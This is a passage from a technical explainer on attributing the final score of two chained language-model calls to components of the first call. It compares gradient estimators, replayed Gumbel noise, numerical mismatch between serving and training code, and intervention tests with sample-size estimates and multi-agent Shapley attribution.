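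A simple case uses noise spread evenly between −1 and 1. The weight depends on the sum's distance from zero, rising from 0 at distance 0 to 2 at distance 1, then falling back to 0 at distance 2. For the chain with two messages, where A sends *yes* with probability 0.7, the estimates average 0.168, which is the exact value. The noise picks *yes* in only 61% of runs, and the weights correct for the difference. The variance is 0.12, about five times that of the score-function estimator with a control value. Multiplying the weights of several choices increases the variance much further. The mean square of each weight is 4/3, so for 20 choices the mean square of the product is about 315. The score-function estimator is the better choice for a message of any length because its variance grows only in proportion to the number of tokens.

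### Replayed noise in language models

Ravfogel and colleagues use replayed noise to study changes inside a model, as attributing an output to A's components requires. In one experiment they used MEMIT, a technique for editing facts stored in a model's weights, to make GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They had the original model continue 500 sentence openings from Wikipedia, then inferred the noise behind each continuation and replayed it in the edited model. The continuations had nothing to do with the Louvre, yet the edit distance between the two versions was 10 to 15% of their length. Without an edit, replaying the noise would have reproduced every text exactly, so the differences are side effects of the edit.

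They also tried sentences about the Louvre itself. Of 75 texts that had placed it in Paris, 54.6% placed it in Rome after the replay and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. Other details changed too. In one text, the museum's founding date changed from 1308 to 1108 and its founder from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian.

Chatzi and colleagues changed the text instead of the model. Using 2,000 questions from real conversations and two 8-billion-parameter models, they replaced one randomly chosen token in each answer, then had the model regenerate everything after it. In every sampling setting they report, the new text was closer to the original with replayed sampling noise than with fresh noise.

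In a more recent application, *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) infer the noise from students' essays and summaries rather than from model-written text. They then ask a language model for a version that deserves a different mark, and replay the noise, scaled by a factor β, to keep the new text close to the student's. The table gives their results with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two datasets, CLASSE (summaries) and DREsS (essays). Similarity is 1 minus the normalised edit distance, and validity measures how well the new text's mark agrees with the intended one.

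| Model | Noise | CLASSE similarity / validity | DREsS similarity / validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained for the task | Not replayed | 0.314 / 0.183 | 0.305 / 0.188 |
| Untrained for the task | Replayed | 0.560 / 0.168 | 0.402 / 0.148 |
| Trained for the task | Not replayed | 0.324 / 0.688 | 0.224 / 0.608 |
| Trained for the task | Replayed | 0.391 / 0.668 | 0.477 / 0.404 |

Replaying the noise makes the texts more similar in every comparison. For the trained model, it lowers validity a little on the summaries and a lot on the essays. Four teachers compared the rewritten summaries with those of a model that was simply asked to make minimal edits. When they saw a difference in similarity, they judged the replayed version closer to the original 62% of the time.

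These results show that the noise carries information about a text, but two features of the method make it unsuitable for attribution as it stands. McNichols and colleagues set β to 0.1 for the summaries and 0.05 for the essays. Scaling ordinary Gumbel noise by 0.1 is equivalent to sampling at temperature 0.1, so the replay describes a much less random system than the one used to infer the noise. Their shortcut for inferring the noise also requires the winning sum to exceed the highest logit. In the running example, 24% of genuine draws don't meet this condition, and excluding them would lower the estimated *no*-to-*yes* switching rate from 0.14 to about 0.08.

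They also warn that the noise is "residual-like" when the model finds the observed text improbable, because the noise then has to account for everything the model failed to predict. A message that A wrote avoids this problem, as long as the inference uses A's exact prompt and sampling settings.

### Other noise, other counterfactuals

Which message a changed A would have sent in a given run depends on both A's probabilities and the *coupling*, the rule that links the random numbers to the tokens before and after the change. Gumbel noise gives one coupling, and dividing the interval from 0 to 1 among the tokens, as in the first example of sampling, gives others. Arya and colleagues show that under these interval couplings, a small change can only switch a token to one of its neighbours along the interval.

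The last column of the table uses the expense claim, where removing the word *unclear* raises the probability of *yes* from 0.70 to about 0.85.

| Coupling | Switching rates when the logit for *yes* rises | Gradient | *No* runs that become *yes* without *unclear* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel noise | *no* to *yes* 0.14, *maybe* to *yes* 0.07 | 0.14 | 31% |
| Interval, order *yes*, *no*, *maybe* | *no* to *yes* 0.21, *maybe* to *no* 0.07 | 0.14 | 74% |
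| Interval, order *yes*, *maybe*, *no* | *maybe* to *yes* 0.21, *no* to *maybe* 0.14 | 0.14 | 24% |

All three couplings produce the same messages with the same frequencies, both before and after the change, so no experiment that measures those frequencies can show which is right. They give the same gradient but different answers about whether *unclear* was responsible for a particular *no*. Ravfogel and colleagues make the general point that two causal models can predict the same results for every intervention and still differ on what would have happened in a given case.

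One reason to prefer Gumbel noise, given by Chatzi and colleagues, is its *counterfactual stability*: a token that won before the change can lose only to a token whose probability has risen relative to its own. The second row of the table breaks this rule, because *maybe* becomes *no* although the change affected neither logit. Ravfogel and colleagues add that if a model picks the token with the largest sum of logit and independent noise, only Gumbel noise reproduces the softmax probabilities. They acknowledge that picking tokens this way is an assumption, and defend it partly by its long use in research on human choices. Top-k and top-p sampling can break the stability rule even with Gumbel noise.

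For a chain in use, the code may determine the answer. The default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, uses the Gumbel-max method (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*). If A runs on that sampler and someone recorded the random-number generator's states, a replay shows what this program would have done with those random numbers. That result is a fact about the software, although a different sampler with identical probabilities would have given a different result.

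The coupling affects any measure that compares runs one by one, even after averaging. In an example from Corvelo Benz and colleagues, three models answer two questions and are ranked by how often each beats the others. One model comes last when all three use independent noise and first when they share it. An attribution defined as "the share of runs in which this component made the result worse" would also depend on the coupling. The average difference in score does not, because it depends only on how often each message occurs.

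### After the first changed token

In a long message, even a small change usually alters at least one token. If a component raises the logit for *yes* by 0.1 at each of 100 independent positions, about 87% of replayed messages contain at least one different token. In real text, a different token also changes the context and logits for every later token, so the same noise may then select unrelated tokens.

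Chatzi and colleagues illustrate this with a story about a ship's captain. They changed her name from Lyra to Maeve and replayed the noise. The two stories are identical except for the name until "Lyra finally spotted the island" becomes "she finally spotted its shimmering shores". After that the plots diverge, and Lyra loses her crew and family while Maeve gets back her lost love. If call B judged whether each story ends happily, it would probably give opposite answers, and an attribution would assign the whole difference to the name. That is correct for this set of random numbers, but it is little evidence of whether the name generally makes endings happier.

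Replaying noise by position can also misalign it with the words. If the changed message has one extra word early on, the noise that helped choose the eighth word of the original now helps choose what had been the seventh. From then on, the two messages use the same random numbers for different choices, even if their content is still similar.

One can prevent the divergence by forcing the later tokens to stay as they were, but this leaves out any effect the change has through those tokens. Chatzi and colleagues measured effects both ways in a test for bias, where a model invented people with attributes such as sex, occupation and income. They measured the *direct* effect of sex on income by keeping all the attributes in between fixed, and the *total* effect by letting the model rewrite those attributes as well. In Llama 3, both effects were moderate, and the total effect varied more from person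 to person. For a message between two calls, the direct effect can depend on texts that A would hardly ever write, such as one that opens with *approve* and then lists reasons for rejection.

For averages, divergence costs precision but doesn't cause bias. If f and f′ are the final scores before and after a change, then

Var(f′ − f) = Var(f) + Var(f′) − 2 Cov(f, f′)

The covariance is zero with fresh noise and usually positive with shared noise. Removing the component that adds 1.95 to the logit for *yes* lowers the expected score by 0.30. For this component, shared Gumbel noise cuts the variance of the difference from 0.21 to 0.13, which reduces the standard error over a hundred pairs of runs from 0.046 to 0.035.

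Corvelo Benz and colleagues measured this saving on multiple-choice questions about computer science, where the answer is a single letter. Shared noise reduced the number of samples needed to compare a 1-billion and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by 40%. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models, and there was essentially none for very different models. A small change inside A leaves the two versions of the call very similar at the first token, but the covariance between their scores depends on how much of that similarity remains at the end of the message.

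## How can one test whether an attribution describes the system that runs?

The most direct way to learn what a change inside call A does is to make the change, run the chain many times, and compare the average scores. The other methods estimate an effect without making the change, and they do not all estimate the same effect.

| Method | What it estimates | One run or the average | Does B read real tokens? | Access needed |
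|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attributions joined through the text | Which inputs made the recorded message probable, and which of its words B's output was sensitive to | One run | Yes | Weights of both calls |
| Exact gradient | How the expected score responds to a small change inside A | Average | Yes | A's weights, B's score for every possible message |
| Score-function estimator | The same | Average | Yes | A's weights, B's final scores |
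| Running B on the likeliest alternatives | The same, apart from the tokens left out | Average | Yes | A's weights, B's final scores for many extra messages |
| Straight-through estimator | The same, if B's score changes in a straight line between tokens | Average | Yes, but the gradient extrapolates towards blends | Weights of both calls, a shared vocabulary |
| Gumbel-softmax blends | How the average score of a smoothed chain responds to a small change inside A | Average | No | Weights of both calls, a shared vocabulary |
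| Replayed noise | What a changed A would have sent with the same random numbers | One run, or the average of many | Yes | A's logits and noise, B's final scores |
| Repeated runs with and without a change | How much that change alters the expected score | Average | Yes | The ability to change A, B's final scores |

Two methods in different rows can therefore disagree even if both calculations are correct.

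### Sensitivity and dependence

Suppose A has to copy a fact from a document into its message, and the fact is a single token. A writes the right token with probability 0.9999. The final score is 1 if the message contains that token and 0 if it does not. The exact gradient for the token's logit is

0.9999 × (1 − 0.9999) ≈ 0.0001

Replacing the token in the message changes the score by 1, which is 10,000 times as much.

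The gradient measures *sensitivity*, or how the expected score responds to a small change in A. The replacement measures *dependence*, or how much B's score depends on the content of the message. For any token k, the two are related by

∂F/∂z_k = p_k × (1 − p_k) × (f_k − f_other)

where f_other is the average score after the other tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The last factor is the dependence, and p_k × (1 − p_k) is never more than 0.25. A large gradient therefore always comes with a dependence at least four times as large, but a small gradient says nothing about the dependence.

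Large changes inside A can also have effects that the gradient misses. Suppose a component with activity 1 adds 12 to the logit of the right token. The gradient with respect to that activity is only about 0.0012. But removing the component lowers the token's *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), from 9.2 to −2.8, so the probability falls to about 0.06 and the expected score drops by 0.94. Integrated gradients would attribute the full 0.94 to the component if A sampled new texts at every step of the path, because the path passes through the region where the token's probability is near 0.5 and the gradient is large.

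More sampling at the original activity would not help much. In 99% of sets of 100 runs, A copies the token correctly every time, so with the average score as the control value, the score-function estimate is exactly zero for every component in A.

One needs the sensitivity to make the copying slightly more reliable, and the dependence to know whether B's answer relied on the copied fact. One can measure the dependence by replacing the token and running B again.

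### Differences between the two systems

An attribution can also measure the right kind of effect in a different system from the one that runs, for example by assuming sampling when the system decodes greedily. Suppose a component contributes 1 to A's logit for *yes* in the running example, so removing it lowers the logit from 1.95 to 0.95. If A samples at temperature 1, the expected score falls from 0.70 to 0.54. If A decodes greedily, *yes* still has the highest logit and the score stays at 0.9. A gradient computed for the sampling chain would give the component an influence that it does not have in the greedy chain.

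Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, list the mismatches that arise when one program samples texts and another computes gradients. These include the effects of truncating texts, retokenizing them, and selecting them by reward. Selection biases the average, and the same bias can affect attributions made from logs that leave out failed runs.

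A parser between the calls can have a similar effect. Suppose it accepts *yes* and *no* but rejects *maybe*. The gradient then depends on what the software does with a rejected message:

| What happens to *maybe* | Expected score | Gradient (*yes*, *no*, *maybe*) |
|---|---|---|
| B reads it, as before | 0.70 | 0.14, −0.12, −0.02 |
| The chain stops with a score of 0 | 0.65 | 0.175, −0.11, −0.065 |
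| The software runs A again until the parser accepts | 0.72 | 0.14, −0.14, 0 |

In the last row, the messages that reach B no longer follow A's probabilities. If we weight A's log-probability gradients by the final scores of the accepted messages, without a control value, the estimate for *maybe* averages −0.07 instead of 0. This error, which Li and colleagues call the *drift*, equals the average score multiplied by the average derivative of the log-probability. The average derivative is zero only if the messages and the log-probabilities come from the same distribution.

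For a one-token message, subtracting the average accepted score removes the drift completely. For a longer message, one average for the whole run isn't enough, because the expected score rises after a good beginning and falls after a bad one. Li and colleagues describe a correction that subtracts, at every position, the average derivative under the sampling program's probabilities. This removes the drift, but smaller biases can remain.

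### Rounding errors between programs

Even with the same weights and sampling settings, two programs can compute different logits. Computers round each sum to a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The program that serves a model quickly and the one that computes its gradients usually add in different orders. When two tokens are nearly tied, this difference can change which one greedy decoding picks.

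The order can also change within one program. Even greedy outputs may depend on whether a request runs alone or in a batch, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect over 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With greedy decoding in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or nearly three of the 30 problems. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, it was 1.04 points. In FP32, a 32-bit format, the standard deviations were 0 and 0.12 points, respectively.

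In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, on identical hardware. Across six models and three benchmarks, 49 to 100% of prompts produced different texts in the two formats. Repeated runs in the same format were identical, so checking that a chain is repeatable would not have revealed the difference between formats. For TinyLlama on mathematics questions, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001 where the outputs diverged and 5.9 in matched cases where they agreed.

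Different texts can lead to the same result. For Qwen2.5-3B on programming problems, 26.2% of the texts were identical in the two formats, but 97.6% of the programs had the same test outcome. On mathematics questions, however, changing the format switched 19% of the model's answers between right and wrong. In those cases, an attribution of a greedy chain's score could differ between formats.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) directly examines the gap between serving and gradient code. It reports that, in one greedy response from Qwen3-8B, the two programs gave nearly equal log-probabilities at most positions. At one position, however, the serving program produced "that", while the gradient program assigned a 56% probability to a colon followed by a blank line.

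The same paper tested whether training updates moved token probabilities in the intended direction. During the first ten steps of training Qwen3-1.7B on school mathematics, 17.3% of the changes in log-probability had the wrong sign. When the serving code matched the gradient code exactly, none did. This is strong evidence that small numerical differences can spoil a gradient. The zero is surprising, though, because all tokens share the same weights, so an update that helps one token can hurt another even when the code matches. The result needs independent replication.

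The size of the gap also depends on the architecture. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found small differences in a *dense* model. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, called experts, most differences were small but a few were very large. A major reason was that the two programs sometimes chose different experts.

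They write the ratio of the gradient program's probability p to the serving program's probability as

k = p + (1 − p) × exp(ε)

where ε is the difference in log-odds. They found that the spread of ε hardly depends on how confident the model is. This has an awkward consequence for attribution. In the copying example, with p = 0.9999, a difference of ε = 1 changes the token's probability by less than 0.02%. But the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, which changes by a factor of about 2.7. Comparing the two programs' probabilities for a recorded message is a cheap and useful check, but close agreement on confident tokens does not mean that their gradients agree.

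### A test by intervention

Running the chain with real changes tests all these mismatches together. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a definition that suits such a test. An attribution is faithful, relative to a stated set of interventions, if its scores predict the observed effects of those interventions within a stated tolerance. For a chain of two calls, the test could go as follows:

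1. Keep the chain exactly as it runs in use, including its prompts, sampling settings, parser, hardware and number format, and choose the final score.
2. On one set of inputs, use each attribution method to select the same number of components in A and to predict the effect of switching each one off. Select random components from the same layers as a control.
3. On new inputs, switch off one component while A writes its message, then let B read the message as ordinary text. If both calls use the same model, leave the component on in B.
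4. Repeat many times with and without the change, mixing the two kinds of run so that they share the same conditions.
5. Compare the predicted and measured effects by sign, rank and size, with a confidence interval for each measured effect.

An intervention on the running example shows why sign and size need separate comparisons. Suppose B has the first curve from the discussion of the straight-through estimator, so its scores for real tokens are still 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. Raising A's logit for *yes* by 1 increases the expected score from 0.70 to 0.81. The exact gradient predicts an increase of 0.14, which has the right sign but is somewhat too large because the probability of *yes* cannot keep growing at the same rate. The straight-through estimator predicts a decrease of 0.028, which has the wrong sign. The exact gradient's error in size only means that the intervention was too large for a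 gradient to predict accurately. A smaller intervention, or an average of the gradient along a path, would be a fairer test of size.

The random control matters because almost any damage to a model can lower its score. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested attributions within single models by keeping the highest-ranked fifth of the input tokens, removing the rest, and comparing each selection with 50 random selections of the same size. In 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method, the selected tokens preserved the model's prediction less often than random ones. Even if an attribution outperforms all 50 random selections, the p-value can't be lower than 1/51, or about 0.02.

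A control without any change is also necessary. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) tests the steps of an agent, a model that acts through software tools, by resampling a step from the unchanged model and continuing from there. Resampling an early, irrelevant step can still change the outcome, because the agent then resamples all the later steps, including the decisive one. Shah therefore takes the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero as the point where the outcome was settled. That choice depends on the number of runs, since a small sample may miss a real effect at a later step. For the test of A and B, the simplest solution is to compare changed runs with fresh unchanged runs instead of one recorded run.

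Shah checked the method on artificial processes whose causes were known. In one, a failure required two particular steps to go wrong together. The method assigned the three steps responsibilities of 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. Their unrounded total was 0.909, compared with an exact total of 0.91. A similar artificial chain would be a sensible first test for the attribution methods in the table, because it would expose software errors before anyone applied the methods to a language model.

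In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared internal measures with reruns, although they did so within one model's written reasoning rather than between chained calls. They used 20 solutions that a 14-billion-parameter model had written to difficult mathematics problems. For every sentence, they sampled 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that restarted just before it, so that the model wrote a replacement. When they measured the effect on the final answer, they counted only replacements with a sufficiently different meaning, because a paraphrase reveals little about whether the original sentence mattered.

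One internal measure was the attention that certain parts of the model gave to each sentence. Its rank correlation with the effects of resampling averaged 0.22. A second measure, the change in later predictions when attention to a sentence was blocked, had an average correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Noise in the reruns lowers these figures, and Bogdan and colleagues point out that the measures capture partly different kinds of influence. Still, the correlations are too low for either measure to replace the reruns.

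One search of the preprint server arXiv, limited to papers since January 2025, found no comparable result for gradients between calls. None of the eight papers it returned appeared to compare straight-through, Gumbel-softmax and score-function attributions with interventions on chained language models, though a single search could easily have missed such a study. The overlap of 0.305 for Integrated Policy Gradient comes from interventions on one model writing one text, and the attribution accuracy reported for Gradient-Based Connections only measures whether the selected agents handle the right subject.

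### How many runs are enough

Suppose the final score is success or failure, and switching off a component lowers the success rate from 0.70 to 0.65. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370

runs with the component and another 1,370 without it. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change. The requirement depends on both the size of the change and the starting rate:

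| Success rate before and after | Runs of each kind |
|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.90 | 430 |
| 0.70 and 0.60 | 350 |
| 0.70 and 0.65 | 1,370 |
| 0.50 and 0.45 | 1,560 |
| 0.70 and 0.69 | 33,200 |

With 100 runs of each kind, the test would detect the fall from 0.70 to 0.65 only about 12% of the time. With 1,370 of each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference still extends about 0.035 in each direction, so the test can establish the sign of the effect but estimate its size only roughly.

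To compare rankings, we need the effects of many components. Testing 20 components against one shared set of unchanged runs would take 21 sets of 1,370 runs, or nearly 29,000 in total. If the 5% limit on false alarms is to cover all 20 comparisons, each set needs about 2,600 runs, for a total of about 55,000. Replaying the sampling noise can reduce these numbers. In the earlier example, it cut the variance of a difference from 0.21 to 0.13, which would reduce 1,370 pairs to about 850.

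These figures count independent runs. If all 1,370 runs use the same input, they measure the effect on that input and reveal little about the effect on others. The runs should cover many inputs, and the confidence interval should account for how much the effect varies between inputs.

### The choice of what to remove

The test has no single correct way to remove something from a chain. In one of Basu and Chakraborty's comparisons, the input tokens that a Llama model attended to most beat random selections 86.4% of the time when the software deleted all the other tokens. They did so 42.6% of the time when it replaced the other tokens with tokens from different texts. Deletion produces broken sentences, and replacement can introduce misleading words. In five of 28 such comparisons, changing the method moved the result across the threshold for positive evidence.

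The same difficulty arises with whole agents. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, compared four interventions on teams of four to six agents:

- removing the agent and running the team without it
- having a language model estimate how the team would have done without it
- replacing the model behind the agent with another one, GPT-OSS-120B
- giving the agent an improved prompt

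They tested the teams on four benchmarks, using 100 tasks for the attribution and 200 different tasks to check it, and ran every configuration three times. They measured each agent's importance with several formulas, including the *Shapley value*, which averages the effect of changing one agent over all combinations of changes to the others.

The interventions distributed importance across agents quite differently. The table shows how evenly each one spread it on PlanCraft, a planning task based on Minecraft. A value of 1 means all agents were equally important, and 0 means one agent had all the importance.

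| Intervention | Independent agents | Agents that all exchange messages | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0.724 | 0.713 | 0.580 |
| Estimated removal | 0.860 | 0.808 | 0.422 |
| Another model | 0.711 | 0.469 | 0.929 |
| Improved prompt | 0.796 | 0.657 | 0.811 |

Removing the coordinator from a team of agents can stop the whole system, so the coordinator appears far more important than the other agents. Replacing the coordinator's model instead keeps the role in place, and the agents' measured importance becomes almost equal. Removal therefore partly measures whether the system can run at all, which may not be useful to someone judging the quality of an agent's work.

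Estimated removal took little compute but was unreliable. The language model's predictions about individual PlanCraft tasks were wrong in 30 to 52% of cases, usually because it predicted success where the team failed. GPT-5.4 did not make better predictions than GPT-5-mini, a less capable model.

The choice also affected which agent to improve. When Lu and colleagues improved only one agent's prompt, the average success rate was 44.2% if they chose that agent by the effect of removing it, and 48.0% if they chose it by the effect of improving its prompt. An attribution used to decide which component to adjust should likewise be tested by adjusting components, because deleting them would measure something else.

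The choice of outcome score matters as much as the choice of intervention. In a team of medical agents, replacing the model behind the "specialist" slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the score for ethical reasoning by 0.06. Replacing the model behind the "safety reviewer" lowered accuracy by 0.010 and the ethics score by 0.08. A change of 0.010 is hard to distinguish from noise, but the larger changes in the ethics score suggest that ranking agents by their effect on accuracy would not give the same order as ranking them by their effect on ethical reasoning.

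Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use one recorded run and no reruns, and in this respect their method resembles attribution through fixed text. A language model reads the run and traces each scored item in the final answer back to the agents that supplied or transformed the information. The method then divides the credit for each item among the agents that item required.

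On 50 medical questions, Jiang and colleagues compared the method with Shapley values from running every combination of three agents:

| Method | Rank correlation with the Shapley values | Average calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Running every combination | 1.000 | 95.9 |
| Removing one agent at a time | 0.575 | 54.8 |
| A language model's overall judgement | 0.479 | 13.7 |
| Tracing information in one run | 0.814 | 13.7 |

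The agreement is good, but the conditions were favourable. Each agent worked on a separate part of the question, so none could affect another's message, and the main analysis left out scoring items on which repeated judgements disagreed. The comparison therefore excludes the effect of A's message on B's text in a chain where B reads what A wrote.

In their second experiment, Jiang and colleagues used four workflows in which agents had different roles, with 50 cases per workflow. They planted false statements of three strengths in each agent's output, and also removed each agent, then compared the fall in score with the agent's credit from the unaltered run. The average rank correlation was 0.612 for weak false statements, 0.868 for medium and strong ones, and 0.810 for removal. Many of the individual correlations are 0.9, 0.7 or 0.5, which are typical values when ranking five items. If the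 workflows had about five agents, a correlation of 0.7 could mean that three of the five were out of place.

Jiang and colleagues also found that removal underrates agents that duplicate each other's work. As with the two phrases that both supported *yes* under greedy choice, removing one of two agents that supply the same fact has no effect, but removing both lowers the score from 1 to 0. If the answer needs a different fact from each agent, removing either one lowers the score by 1, and the two effects add up to 2. Removing the agents one at a time and then together therefore distinguishes a backup from a requirement, but the Shapley value doesn't, because it gives each agent half the credit in both situations.
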